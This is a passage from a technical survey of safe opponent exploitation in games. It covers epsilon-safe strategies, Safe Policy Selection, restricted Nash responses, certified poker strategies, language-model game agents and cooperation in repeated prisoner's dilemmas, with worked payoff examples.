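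An agent that follows its belief with probability λ and otherwise tosses a coin reaches both limits exactly. Each unit of opportunity it gains therefore adds one unit of risk.

Risk in this sense is a form of regret, so even the coin-tosser has a risk of 1, although its expected payoff is never below 0. The agent that follows its belief with probability λ has a lowest expected payoff of −λ, so its strategy is epsilon-safe with epsilon equal to λ.

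The general result covers any two-player game in which each player chooses one action or a mixture of actions. Let μ be the largest expected payoff, positive or negative in sign, that the agent could have against any strategy it considers possible. Let ν be the lowest payoff that a best response earns against those strategies, and let η measure how far apart two of them can be, up to a maximum of 2. An agent that mixes its best response and its security strategy in the proportions λ and 1 − λ then has:

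missed opportunity ≤ (1 − λ)(μ − ν)

risk ≤ (1 − λ)(μ − ν) + λμη

In matching pennies, μ is 1, ν is 0 and η is 2, which again gives 1 − λ and 1 + λ. A shorter list of possible strategies can reduce η and therefore the risk, but the main bounds assume that the list includes the opponent's true strategy. The matching impossibility result shows that a wrong prediction can do as much harm in some games as in matching pennies, but it doesn't show this for all games.

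The tradeoff is more favorable in the two-by-two game. The security strategy can miss out on 1.8 and has a risk of 1.8, while full trust misses nothing and has a risk of 3. Trusting its belief completely therefore gives the agent 1.8 more opportunity and 1.2 more risk. The worst error is to expect column 2 when the opponent plays column 1, because the agent then loses 1 when it could have won 2.

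Li and colleagues also give bounds for games with many rounds in which the situation changes, but the upper bounds are too loose to help a developer decide how far to trust a prediction. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, the bound on missed opportunity for an agent that ignores its beliefs is about 400 times the largest payoff in a single round. No agent could fall short by more than 20 times that payoff. The researchers also simulated small games and a contest between rangers and elephant poachers, based on real tracking data. The simulated opponents followed one of six preset types, so none of them tried to mislead the agent.

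### Teaching a false pattern

A clever opponent can deliberately cause large errors. Ganzfried and Sun describe a poker player who plays extremely conservatively at first, waits for the other side to exploit this, and then turns aggressive.

Suppose the agent in the two-by-two game plays its security strategy for 30 rounds while recording the opponent's moves, then plays a best response to the recorded frequencies. The opponent plays column 1 in all 30 rounds. This doesn't increase the opponent's losses, because the security strategy earns the agent 0.2 against either column. In round 31 the agent switches to row 1 and the opponent switches to column 2. The recorded frequency of column 1 stays above 0.4 for another 45 rounds, and the agent loses 1 in each of them. Its expected total over the 75 rounds is −39, compared with 15 if it had kept playing the security strategy.

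If the agent had played row 1 from the start, it would have won 60 while the opponent was setting the trap and then lost 45. Its total would have been 15, the same as from the security strategy. An opponent setting such a trap loses more when the agent exploits the pattern early than when the agent spends a long period cautiously observing.

This protection does not last. Once the recorded frequency is close to 0.4, an opponent that knows the agent's rule can predict every switch between rows and win every round. Forgetting old data helps only partly. An agent that counts just the last ten rounds would lose about six rounds after the opponent switches, but the opponent could also teach it the next false pattern sooner.

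Shaping a counterpart's beliefs can also help both sides. At the Royal Society exhibition, another 186 visitors played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy report that their program influenced what visitors expected of it, and that both sides ended up cooperating.

### Rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs

Rock-paper-scissors is a good test of prediction because its security strategy is simple. A player that chooses each action with probability 1/3 has an expected score of 0 against every opponent, so it can't profit from an opponent's habits. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) collected 43 hand-written programs from competitions held in the early 2000s. Some follow a fixed pattern, such as always playing rock or reading moves from the digits of pi. Most of the competitors' entries adapt to the history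 of the match. Each match has 1,000 rounds, and a player scores 1 point for winning a round and −1 for losing one.

| Player | Average score per match | Largest average loss to any of the 43 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 |
| PopRL | 258 | 11 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255 | 5 |
| Chinchilla 70B (language model) | 201 | 46 |
| Random play | 0 | 9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

(The loss for random play is a product of noise, since its true expected loss is zero.)

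Iocaine Powder and Greenberg won the original competitions. Iocaine Powder runs several predictors at once, including one that guesses at random. For each predictor it considers six responses, some of which assume the opponent has anticipated the obvious reply or the answer to that reply. It then plays the combination of predictor and response that would have done best so far. If an opponent sets up a false pattern to mislead it, a different combination soon has the better record, and Iocaine Powder switches to that one. Greenberg adds more predictors to the same design.

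The language model received no training for the game. Lanctot and colleagues gave it the history of the match, asked it to predict the opponent's next move, and played the action that beats the most likely answer. It predicted well enough to place fourth among the programs on a measure that subtracts the largest loss from the average score. But it chose its moves without randomness, so an opponent with a copy of the model could win all 1,000 rounds. The loss of 46 is only the worst result against these 43 programs, none of which was built to beat it. New attackers that Lanctot and colleagues trained against the 43 programs won an average of 420 points per match, compared with 316 for the best attacker already in the collection.

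Unfamiliar opponents also reduced the gains from prediction. A learning agent that trained against all 43 programs scored about 220 per match. When it trained against only 33 and then played the other ten, it averaged between 120 and 130. Random play earns zero, so many of the programs probably shared some patterns of play. But the ten came from the same two competitions as the 33, and an opponent from elsewhere might have less in common with them.

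### Opponent models in language-model agents

*SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models make unstable predictions when they reason freely about a game. In one small poker game, a model's probability estimates for the opponent's next move ranged from 10% to 90% in identical situations. The paper's method, also called SAGE, adds structure to this reasoning without further training. It gives the model an equilibrium strategy as a starting point and a running estimate of the opponent's style, weighted 85% to the whole history and 15% to the last ten games. It also prompts the model with possibilities it may have overlooked in similar earlier situations.

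Chen and colleagues tested SAGE in three games: Leduc hold'em, which is poker with a six-card deck; Liar's Dice, in which players make claims about hidden dice and challenge each other's claims; and Goofspiel, in which players bid numbered cards for prizes. The table gives average payoffs per game against six styles of opponent. The equilibrium program is a version of counterfactual regret minimisation without a language model.

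| Agent | Leduc hold'em | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.44 |
| With equilibrium advice only | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.41 |
| With estimates of the opponent only | 0.93 | 0.20 | 2.05 |
| Equilibrium program | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.08 |
| EMO | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hypothetical Minds | 0.82 | 0.47 | 2.84 |
| SAGE | 1.14 | 0.49 | 2.74 |

SAGE earned more than the equilibrium program in all three games, and about two and a half times as much in Goofspiel. Most of these opponents were language models instructed to keep to one style, such as bluffing often or saving high cards, which suited an agent that looks for stable habits.

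Explicitly modeling the opponent did not help every agent. Two earlier designs, EMO and Hypothetical Minds, both reason at length about the opponent. In Liar's Dice, EMO used about 118,000 tokens per game, nearly half of them on the opponent, but earned less than the plain model, which used about 3,300.

The harm from a wrong estimate depended on how it affected the agent's play. In Leduc hold'em, SAGE misclassified a reckless opponent as merely loose and aggressive, but still won a lot because the two styles call for similar responses. In Liar's Dice, it misclassified a conservative player as a random one, which reduced its payoff.

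In another test, opponents changed style halfway through a match. SAGE earned more than the equilibrium program in Leduc hold'em (23 against 10) and Goofspiel (298 against 107), but less in Liar's Dice (34 against 42). A variant that used Bayesian updating without the separate estimate from recent games did worse than SAGE in all three, as one would expect of a method that adjusts slowly. However, the style changes were scripted and did not respond to SAGE's play.

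SAGE also played other agents directly, most of them language models with their own memory, planning and opponent models. These opponents could adapt but had not been trained to defeat SAGE. Against the equilibrium program, SAGE lost 0.13 per game in Liar's Dice and 0.03 in Goofspiel, and won 0.50 in Leduc hold'em. Each result comes from only 60 games. The equilibrium program's exploitability in Leduc hold'em was below 0.01, so most of SAGE's gain there must have been luck. The two small losses may also be luck.

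SAGE's worst result came in Leduc hold'em, against the language model that had equilibrium advice but no estimates of its opponent. SAGE classified this opponent as reckless, won 8% of the games, and lost an average of 2.97 chips per game. The equilibrium program's expected loss would have been at most 0.01 chips per game against this or any other opponent. SAGE receives the equilibrium strategy before each decision, but unlike methods designed to cap the loss, it doesn't limit how far the model may depart from that strategy.

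## Exploiting an opponent within a fixed limit on loss

An agent can cap its loss, however confident it is in its prediction, by choosing only among epsilon-safe strategies, whose worst-case expected payoff is at most epsilon below the security value. In the two-by-two game, the security strategy is to play row 1 with probability 0.4, which gives an expected payoff of 0.2 against either column.

With epsilon at 0.1, the agent must expect at least 0.1 against both columns. If it plays row 1 with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* − 1 against column 1 and 1 − 2*p* against column 2, so *p* has to lie between about 0.37 and 0.45. An agent that predicts column 1 chooses 0.45. It earns 0.35 if the model is right and 0.1 if the opponent plays column 2. Larger limits allow larger departures:

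| Epsilon | Probability of row 1 | Payoff against column 1 | Payoff against column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

In larger games, the agent can find the strategy by solving a linear programme. It maximises its expected payoff against the predicted behaviour, subject to the constraint that its payoff against each column is at least the security value minus epsilon.

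Each additional 0.1 of risk adds 0.15 to the payoff if the opponent plays column 1, so taking the risk raises the expected payoff when the probability of column 1 is above 0.4. An agent that fully trusted its belief that the probability is that high would always play row 1 instead of an intermediate strategy. The limit on loss is for cases where the agent or its owner doubts that belief.

### Safe Policy Selection

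A fixed epsilon works poorly over many rounds. A predictable opponent gives up less than it could, and a clever one can take epsilon from the agent in every round. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, introduced epsilon-safe strategies together with a rule for changing epsilon, which they called Safe Policy Selection. After each round:

new epsilon = old epsilon + allowance + (expected payoff in the last round − security value)

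The expected payoff is the average payoff of the agent's mixed strategy against the opponent's actual move, so the agent's luck in its random draws doesn't affect it. The allowance in round *t* is β/*t*, where β is the gap between the security value and the lowest payoff in the game. In the two-by-two game β is 1.2, so the allowances are 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and so on.

An agent that predicts column 1 starts with an epsilon of 1.2 and always plays row 1. If the opponent plays column 1, the agent earns 1.8 more than the security value and epsilon rises to 3.6. If the opponent plays column 2, the agent earns 1.2 less than the security value, epsilon falls to 0.6, and the agent then plays row 1 with probability 0.7. If predictions keep failing as badly as possible, epsilon equals the current allowance, which falls to 0.12 by the tenth round.

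The agent's total expected shortfall therefore never exceeds the sum of the allowances. That sum grows slowly, to about 6 after 100 rounds and 9 after 1,000, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. In the previous section, an opponent that taught a false pattern left an agent with −39 after 75 rounds. Safe Policy Selection would have guaranteed at least 9 against any opponent.

McCracken and Bowling tested the rule on 24 rock-paper-scissors programs from an early competition. Each program kept its own prediction method, and the rule limited how far it could act on its predictions. Fifteen of the 24 scored significantly higher with the rule, and none scored significantly lower. Without the rule, a program called RussRocker4 lost 530 points per 1,000-round match to a strong opponent, Phasenbott. With the rule it lost only 6, and it still won 992 against the weakest program. The best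 competitor, Iocaine Powder, scored 4,116 over the tournament with the rule and 4,123 without it.

The rule sometimes interfered with good predictions. A program called Knucklehead won 803 points against the weakest program without the rule but only 279 with it, probably because a slight change in how one program played changed how the other responded.

The researchers also tried Hedge, a standard algorithm that shifts probability between following the predictor and playing at random, based on which has earned more. Hedge has a stronger theoretical guarantee because in the long run it does at least as well as either option. But over 1,000 rounds it significantly reduced the scores of five of the stronger programs, and it protected weak programs less than Safe Policy Selection did.

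### Restricted Nash response

Finding the best epsilon-safe strategy is easy in rock-paper-scissors but very hard in poker. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) considered it infeasible even for games of moderate size. They first measured how much such protection matters in poker by modeling seven programs, typically from 5 million hands of play, and computing an approximate best response to each model.

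Every response beat the program it was designed for. The response to A60, a weak program, won 2.17 small bets per hand from it, while an approximate equilibrium strategy wins 0.093. Yet all six responses designed for other programs lost to A60. Two of the programs differed only in how long the same algorithm had run, but the response designed for one still won about 30% less against the other than the response designed for that other program did.

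Johanson and colleagues proposed solving a modified game instead. Before each hand, a random draw that the agent can't see forces the opponent to follow the model with probability *w* and otherwise lets it play freely. The agent's strategy in an equilibrium of this game is called a restricted Nash response. If *w* is 0, the agent plays an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and if *w* is 1, it plays a best response to the model. Counterfactual regret minimisation can still solve the modified game, and each solution took less than a day on one processor.

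They also proved that every restricted Nash response with *w* above 0 is a best epsilon-safe response for some epsilon, meaning that no strategy with an equal or better worst case earns more against the model.

In the two-by-two game, using *w* as the control makes the agent's strategy change abruptly. Let the model be an opponent that always plays column 1. While *w* is below 0.4, the opponent can use its free hands to bring the overall frequency of column 1 to exactly 0.4, where both rows give the agent the same expected payoff, and the agent keeps its security strategy. Once *w* passes 0.4, the frequency of column 1 stays above 0.4 whatever the opponent does with its free hands, so the agent always plays row 1 and its exploitability jumps from 0 to 1.2. The strategy that plays row 1 with probability 0.45 appears only when *w* is exactly 0.4, as one of many equally good solutions. If the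 model instead plays column 1 with probability 0.6, the jump comes when *w* is two thirds.

Poker involves many decisions with separate thresholds, so the overall change is more gradual. The trade-off is also much better than in the small game. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) computes it for Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game, against an opponent that calls too often. With *w* at 0.5, the agent kept 46% of what a best response would gain but had only 6% of its exploitability. A player who tossed a coin to choose between the best response and the equilibrium strategy would have about half the gain and half the exploitability.

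This happens because a best response commits fully to one action even when that action is barely better than the alternative. If calling is worth slightly more than folding against the model, the best response always calls. The best response to the mildest opponent was the most exploitable in that comparison. A restricted response departs from equilibrium mainly where doing so gains a lot against the model and loses little against other opponents.

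Using one value of *w* for the whole game assumes that every part of the model is equally reliable, but data is rarely spread evenly across decisions. After 1,000 hands, an agent may have seen an opponent's first bet 1,000 times and its reply to a late raise only four times. Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling addressed this in 2009 with data-biased responses. As Li and Huang describe them, the modified game has a separate coin toss at each of the opponent's decisions, so *w* can differ from one decision to the next. The agent can then trust its model of the first bet and prepare for almost any reply to the late raise.

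### Risking only what the opponent has given away

The methods so far let the agent's expected total fall at least slightly below what the security strategy would have earned. In *Safe opponent exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012) asked whether an agent could exploit an opponent without any such shortfall. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible but then disproved the conjecture, as Jeary and Turrini (2023) recount in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*.

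Safe exploitation depends on "gifts". An opponent makes a gift when it plays a strategy that is not a best response to one of the agent's equilibrium strategies. That equilibrium strategy then earns more than the security value, and the agent can risk the surplus. One version uses Safe Policy Selection without the allowance. Epsilon starts at 0 and changes only by the difference between the agent's expected payoff and the security value, so the agent's expected total can never fall below what the security value would have provided.

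In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can't give gifts, because no move is a mistake against an agent that plays all three moves with equal probability. Epsilon therefore stays at 0, and the agent keeps playing at random even against an opponent that has played rock 1,000 times in a row. The two-by-two game has the same problem.

Adding a dominated column changes this. Let column 3 pay the agent 3 in both rows. The opponent always has something better to play, so the security value remains 0.2, but an opponent that chooses column 3 once gives the agent 2.8 to risk. The worst sequence after that, for an agent that keeps predicting column 1, is as follows:

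| Round | Epsilon | Probability of row 1 | Opponent plays | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | Column 3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.0 | Column 2 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Column 2 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Column 2 | −0.2 |

The four payoffs add up to 0.8, which is four times the security value, so the agent has nothing left to risk. If the opponent had played column 1 in round 2, the agent would have earned 2 and added another 1.8 to its reserve. One gift can therefore allow many rounds of exploitation if the agent's predictions are good.

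The agent has to count expected payoffs, not actual winnings. In the game without column 3, an agent that plays its security strategy against column 1 wins 2 with probability 0.4. If it treats that win as a gift and always plays row 1 in the next round, an opponent that knows this rule can play column 2. After a loss, the agent returns to its security strategy and expects to earn no more than usual. Its expected total over the two rounds is −0.08, compared with 0.4 if it had played the security strategy in both.

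The gift rule seems too strict for games with few gifts. Safe Policy Selection can lose about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, but it could let RussRocker4 keep winning 992 points from the weakest program. The gift rule would have won nothing on average from any of the programs. It is more attractive in poker, where weak players often give gifts by making moves that lose money even against an equilibrium strategy.

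The rule is also hard to apply in a large game. Liu, Wu and colleagues point out in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* that it requires computing a new epsilon-safe best response for the whole game in every round. It also requires an exact equilibrium, and only approximate ones are available for large games. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the security value with the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting strategy, a standard they call prime-safety. In the two-by-two game, an agent that starts by playing the rows equally often guarantees only 0. Playing column 1 is not a gift under the original rule, but it gives away 0.5 relative to this lower guarantee, so the agent can begin to exploit an opponent that plays it.

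### Exploitation during search

Strong poker programs such as Libratus refine a precomputed blueprint strategy during each hand. If a program could add exploitation at this stage, it would have to solve only the part of the game that it has reached. Liu and colleagues developed Safe Exploitation Search for this purpose. When a hand reaches a new stage, the program estimates how likely the opponent is to hold each possible hand of cards. It then looks for a strategy that maximises a weighted sum of two quantities:

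- the average improvement over the blueprint across the opponent's possible hands, weighted by the estimated probabilities
- the smallest improvement against any hand that the opponent could hold

The setting α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the first quantity. The program predicts only which cards the opponent holds, and assumes that the opponent will respond as well as possible for the rest of the hand.

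That restraint made a large difference when the estimates contained errors. The researchers compared Safe Exploitation Search with a variant that also relied on a prediction of the opponent's later moves. Raising α from 0 to 1 made the variant 33 times as exploitable, and it lost heavily to the opponent it was trying to exploit. The same change less than doubled the exploitability of Safe Exploitation Search, which still won. It won most with α at 0.3, and putting more weight on exploitation reduced its winnings.

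The method's limit on exploitability holds only if α is small enough for the size of the estimation errors. If the estimated probability of some hand may be off by as much as 100% of its probability under equilibrium play, α has to stay below one third. A program can't check this condition without a bound on its estimation errors. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, add that the refined strategy may be less safe than the blueprint and earn less against the actual opponent.

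Adaptation safety is a simpler standard, which requires the refined strategy to be no more exploitable than the blueprint. For example, suppose a rock-paper-scissors player's blueprint chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Against an opponent that always plays scissors, it loses an average of 1/4 per round. If the player swaps the probabilities of rock and paper, it wins an average of 1/4 per round against this opponent, a gain of 1/2. Its worst case is still an average loss of 1/4, now against an opponent that always plays paper, so the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint.

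The program OX-Search maximises the average improvement across the opponent's estimated hands, on the condition that no hand becomes more valuable to an opponent that plays it perfectly. The developer doesn't have to choose a value like α. In tests on Leduc hold'em and the larger Flop hold'em, OX-Search was less exploitable than its blueprint, and errors in the estimates barely changed how exploitable it was. It won about as much as Safe Exploitation Search in Leduc hold'em and more in Flop hold'em. It also did better when the opponent had changed strategy since the program built its model. A search version of restricted Nash response won more in Leduc hold'em when the model was nearly right, but its results worsened quickly as errors grew.

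Adaptation safety guarantees only that the adapted strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. A program whose blueprint has an undiscovered weakness like KataGo's could meet this standard and still lose to an amateur who found the weakness.

### Certifying the strategy before playing it

Some methods try to make the opponent model safe. In *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, Wang, Boularias and colleagues (2011) maintained a set of possible strategies that contained the opponent's true strategy with high probability. Their algorithm's expected payoff exceeded the minimax payoff, also with high probability. Such a guarantee can fail if the set leaves out the true strategy. They tested the algorithm in a table-tennis robot that chose a forehand, backhand or middle position before a person served, and the robot returned more balls once it had learned that person's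 preferences.

Li and Huang instead check the finished strategy. Their method, CS-RNR (short for confidence-scheduled restricted responses), has five steps.

1. **Detect.** The agent groups similar decisions by the opponent, such as all decisions in the first betting round with the same card and no raise to answer. In Leduc hold'em this produces 12 groups and 30 combinations of group and action. For each combination, the agent compares the observed frequency with the equilibrium frequency. It flags a deviation only if a confidence interval lies entirely more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency.
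2. **Model.** The agent assumes the smallest deviation that the interval allows. If the equilibrium folds 20% of the time and the interval for the opponent runs from 38% to 62%, the model adds 18 percentage points to the folding rate. Where the agent has flagged nothing, the model plays the equilibrium.
3. **Solve.** The agent computes restricted responses of the data-biased kind for values of *w* such as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.
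4. **Certify.** For each response, the agent searches the whole game tree for the opponent strategy that would do best against it. The result is the response's exploitability. The agent rejects any response whose exploitability exceeds a budget set by the user.
5. **Deploy.** The agent plays the accepted strategy exactly as certified until the next checkpoint. In an 800-hand match there are six checkpoints, at hands 40, 80, 160, 320, 480 and 640. At each one, the agent can move up by at most two values of *w*, and it moves down if the current value no longer meets the budget.

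The intervals in step 1 are confidence sequences, which stay valid however often the agent checks them. With ordinary 95% intervals, an agent that checked after every hand would eventually find a false deviation in almost any opponent. Li and Huang divide a 5% chance of error among the 30 combinations, so the chance of any false flag in a match against a fixed opponent is at most 5%. This bound assumes the grouping doesn't distort the frequencies too much.

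The loss limit holds without this assumption, because step 4 doesn't use the model. If the certified exploitability is 0.08, the agent's expected payoff is at most 0.08 below the security value, even against an opponent that knows the strategy. A bad model can lead the agent to a response that gains nothing extra, but the expected loss still stays within the limit. In Leduc hold'em, the check took about 3 milliseconds, while computing the response took 6.6 seconds.

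The budget applies to every hand separately, and the agent doesn't have to earn it first. If the budget is 0.15 chips per hand, an ideal opponent could in principle take 120 chips over 800 hands. Safe Policy Selection and the gift rule limit the total loss much more tightly over a long match.

### Results in small games

Li and Huang ran CS-RNR in Leduc hold'em with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, against 24 artificial opponents. Half made one or two glaring errors, such as folding the best possible hand, and the other half departed slightly from equilibrium in every decision. The table shows average gains over the equilibrium payoff in the last fifth of each 800-hand match.

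| Method | Gain in chips per hand | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 24 of 24 | 6.11 |
| Yes-or-no gate | 0.034 | 11 of 24 | Not certified |
| Simple mixing | 0.227 | 13 of 24 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, *w* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 of 24 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 13 of 24 | 0.150 |

The yes-or-no gate plays the equilibrium, tests a suspected weakness in a tenth of the hands, and switches to a full best response only when the tests have clearly made money. CS-RNR gained 6.2 times as much as the gate. The gate lost to three opponents because it kept losing money on tests that stayed inconclusive.

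Simple mixing plays a best response to the same cautious model in half the hands and the equilibrium in the other half. In this comparison, it gained slightly more than CS-RNR but was much more exploitable. Its exploitability reached 2.04, nearly 14 times the budget.

CS-RNR's advantage over a fixed *w* of 0.5 is much smaller. That fixed value also stayed within the loss limit, but nothing ensured that it would, and in a test on six of the opponents a fixed value of 0.7 exceeded the limit by 65%. CS-RNR's main contribution is that the user can set the limit in advance. Still, the need for safety and the limited data together held CS-RNR to only 18% of the gain possible with perfect knowledge.

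Li and Huang then tried opponents designed to defeat the method. One recalculated its best response whenever the agent changed strategy. Against it, the agent's worst expected loss was 0.063 chips per hand, exactly its certified exploitability at the time. The same system without a budget lost 1.79. Another opponent played badly until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to the best response. The agent lost 0.009 chips per hand to this opponent, compared with 1.25 without a budget. Li and Huang also audited 36,000 hands in Leduc hold'em, a larger version of it with five ranks of cards, and a small form of Liar's Dice, and found no loss beyond the certified amount, apart from a small numerical tolerance. Since a theorem establishes the limit, the audit mainly confirms that the program implements the limit correctly.

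The method often gains nothing because it can't confirm what the opponent is doing. Distinguishing a frequency of 0.28 from an equilibrium frequency of 0.10 takes about 1,000 observations under these strict intervals, but 800 hands provide only 40 to 155 per group. With intervals better suited to long matches, CS-RNR began to exploit only one of the 12 subtle opponents within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000.

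An opponent's large errors don't help an agent if they occur in rare situations. In the larger version of Leduc hold'em, three opponents made mistakes that a perfect response could exploit for at least 1.3 chips per hand. CS-RNR gained nothing from these mistakes in 800 hands because the situations in which they occurred hardly ever came up. An agent that meets a stranger for 20 rounds would almost always play the equilibrium throughout.

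### Larger games, shared interests and several players

Certifying the most that a strategy can lose requires a game small enough to search completely. Leduc hold'em has 288 information sets, while real poker variants have vastly more. Training an attacker, as researchers did against KataGo, is not a substitute, because a certificate must give an upper bound on the strategy's worst-case loss and the attacker's winnings give only a lower bound. Li and Huang name trustworthy approximate certificates for full-size poker as a main direction for future work. A market in which agents write free text has no complete game tree to search.

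Loss limits also protect less when interests partly agree. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) considers a counterpart with a punishing move that gives the agent the same bad result whatever the agent does. The security value is then so low that every strategy is safe, and Safe Policy Selection plays a best response to the prediction. Bargaining has this structure, since every offer up to the buyer's valuation of 90 is already a security strategy. An epsilon of 5 adds only offers between 90 and 95, and the limit does not stop the buyer from offering 89 to a seller that would have taken 50.

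Restricted Nash response has two other problems in general-sum games. The modified game may have several equilibria, and a higher *w* can lower the agent's payoff against the predicted behaviour. Damer and Gini therefore propose the Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety. (In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding.) The agent assumes that the counterpart follows the prediction with probability *w* and otherwise sees the agent's strategy and does whatever is best for itself. The agent then chooses the epsilon-safe strategy with the highest expected payoff under that assumption.

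The stag hunt shows how this can help. The agent gets 4 if both players hunt the stag, 1 if it does so alone, 3 if only the counterpart does so, and 2 if both hunt hare. Hunting hare guarantees 2. If *w* is 0, so that the agent ignores the prediction, and epsilon is 0.6, the agent can hunt the stag with probability 0.6, which guarantees 1.4. A counterpart that knows this probability expects 2.8 from the stag and 2.6 from the hare, so it hunts the stag too, and the agent earns 3.6 instead of 2. With epsilon below 0.5, the agent can't make the stag attractive enough to the counterpart and does best to hunt hare. Even with a larger epsilon, the agent gains only if the counterpart can observe or learn what it does.

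In Damer and Gini's 100-round tests, the method did well against counterparts that knew the agent's strategy and pursued their own interests, though it usually needed 10 to 20 rounds to recognise them. It was slower to react to a counterpart that behaved predictably for 50 rounds and then changed, because by then the agent had built up a large epsilon and a strong belief that the counterpart was not responding to it.

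For games with several counterparts, Ganzfried suggests assuming that each one follows its own model with its own probability and otherwise plays a best response. This extends restricted Nash response to any number of players, but it doesn't limit the agent's loss if the counterparts are hostile or work together. Jeary and Turrini think their standard could extend to such games, because it compares the agent only with the worst case of its own starting strategy and doesn't require an agreed optimal strategy. To compute that worst case, the agent would still have to allow for all the counterparts acting as a single opponent.

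## Learning about a counterpart over repeated games while keeping a payoff floor

An agent that will deal with the same counterpart many times can accept a small early loss to find out whether the counterpart will cooperate. In a single prisoner's dilemma this is pointless, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the counterpart does. In repeated play, the counterpart's later moves can depend on what the agent does now.

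### Tit-for-tat's one-point risk

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma that it calls traditional. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the counterpart's previous move. Against a counterpart that always defects, it gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, so its total is one point lower than an agent that always defects would get against the same counterpart. The table gives the agent's total over 100 rounds.

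| Agent's strategy | Counterpart always defects | Counterpart plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 100 | 104 |
| Tit-for-tat | 99 | 300 |

Tit-for-tat therefore risks one point for a possible gain of 196. If these are the only two possible counterparts, the agent should play tit-for-tat whenever it thinks the chance of meeting another tit-for-tat player is above 1 in 197.

Against any counterpart and over any number of rounds, tit-for-tat's total is at most one point below what constant defection guarantees. Tit-for-tat gets less than the security value of 1 only when it cooperates and the counterpart defects. It then defects until the counterpart cooperates, and in that round it gets 5. It therefore gains four points relative to the security value before it can lose another.

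If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns defecting and average 2.5 each per round instead of 3. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, and that can undermine cooperation in earlier rounds too. Tit-for-tat also requires the agent to recognise cooperation, which is difficult when moves aren't labelled. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) uses machine learning to extend strategies from the repeated prisoner's dilemma to more complex games.

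### Threats that support cooperation

Copying a defection is a mild threat. A harsher strategy, called grim trigger, cooperates until the counterpart defects once and then defects forever. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *d*. A counterpart that keeps cooperating with a grim-trigger player expects a total of 3/(1 − *d*). If it defects now, it gets 5 and then at most 1 per round, for an expected total of at most 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is at least as good when *d* is 1/2 or more.

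The same reasoning works in many other games. A player's minmax value is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to, and with two players who can randomise, it equals the security value. If an arrangement gives both players more than their minmax values, each can support it by threatening to push the other down to that value. The folk theorem makes this precise. Crandall and Goodrich (2011) point out in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* that the theorem also implies that many repeated games have infinitely many equilibria, so an agent can't use it to work out which one a stranger has in mind.

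Michael Littman and Peter Stone built such a threat into a program called Godfather. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2006) describes how Godfather picks the outcome with the highest payoff for itself among those that give the counterpart at least its security value, then plays its own part of that outcome. If the counterpart deviates, Godfather limits the counterpart's payoff to that security value until the counterpart complies.

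Punishing a counterpart can conflict with protecting oneself. Defecting does both in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Chicken an agent protects itself by swerving and punishes by going straight. An agent with a strict floor cannot keep up that punishment, so even when the game is repeated, a counterpart that knows about the floor does best to go straight in every round, as Powers and colleagues note.

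### Three criteria for a learning agent

Since no strategy does best against every possible counterpart, a designer has to decide what to demand of a learning agent. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose three requirements for its average payoff:

- Targeted optimality: against any counterpart in a class that the designer chooses, the agent earns nearly as much as a best response would.
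- Compatibility: against a copy of itself, the agent earns nearly as much as in its least favourable efficient equilibrium. (An equilibrium counts as efficient here if no other equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other.)
- Safety: against anyone at all, the agent earns nearly its security value.

The agent must meet these standards with high probability after a number of rounds that doesn't grow too fast with the size of the game or the precision required.

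Powers and Shoham's own algorithm targets stationary counterparts, which choose their actions with the same probabilities in every round. It has four phases:

1. The agent tries to lead. It plays the mixed strategy that would pay it most if the counterpart learned to respond optimally.
2. After a set number of rounds, the agent starts checking whether this strategy earns what it should. If it doesn't, the agent may switch, with some probability in each round, to a best response to the counterpart's past behaviour.
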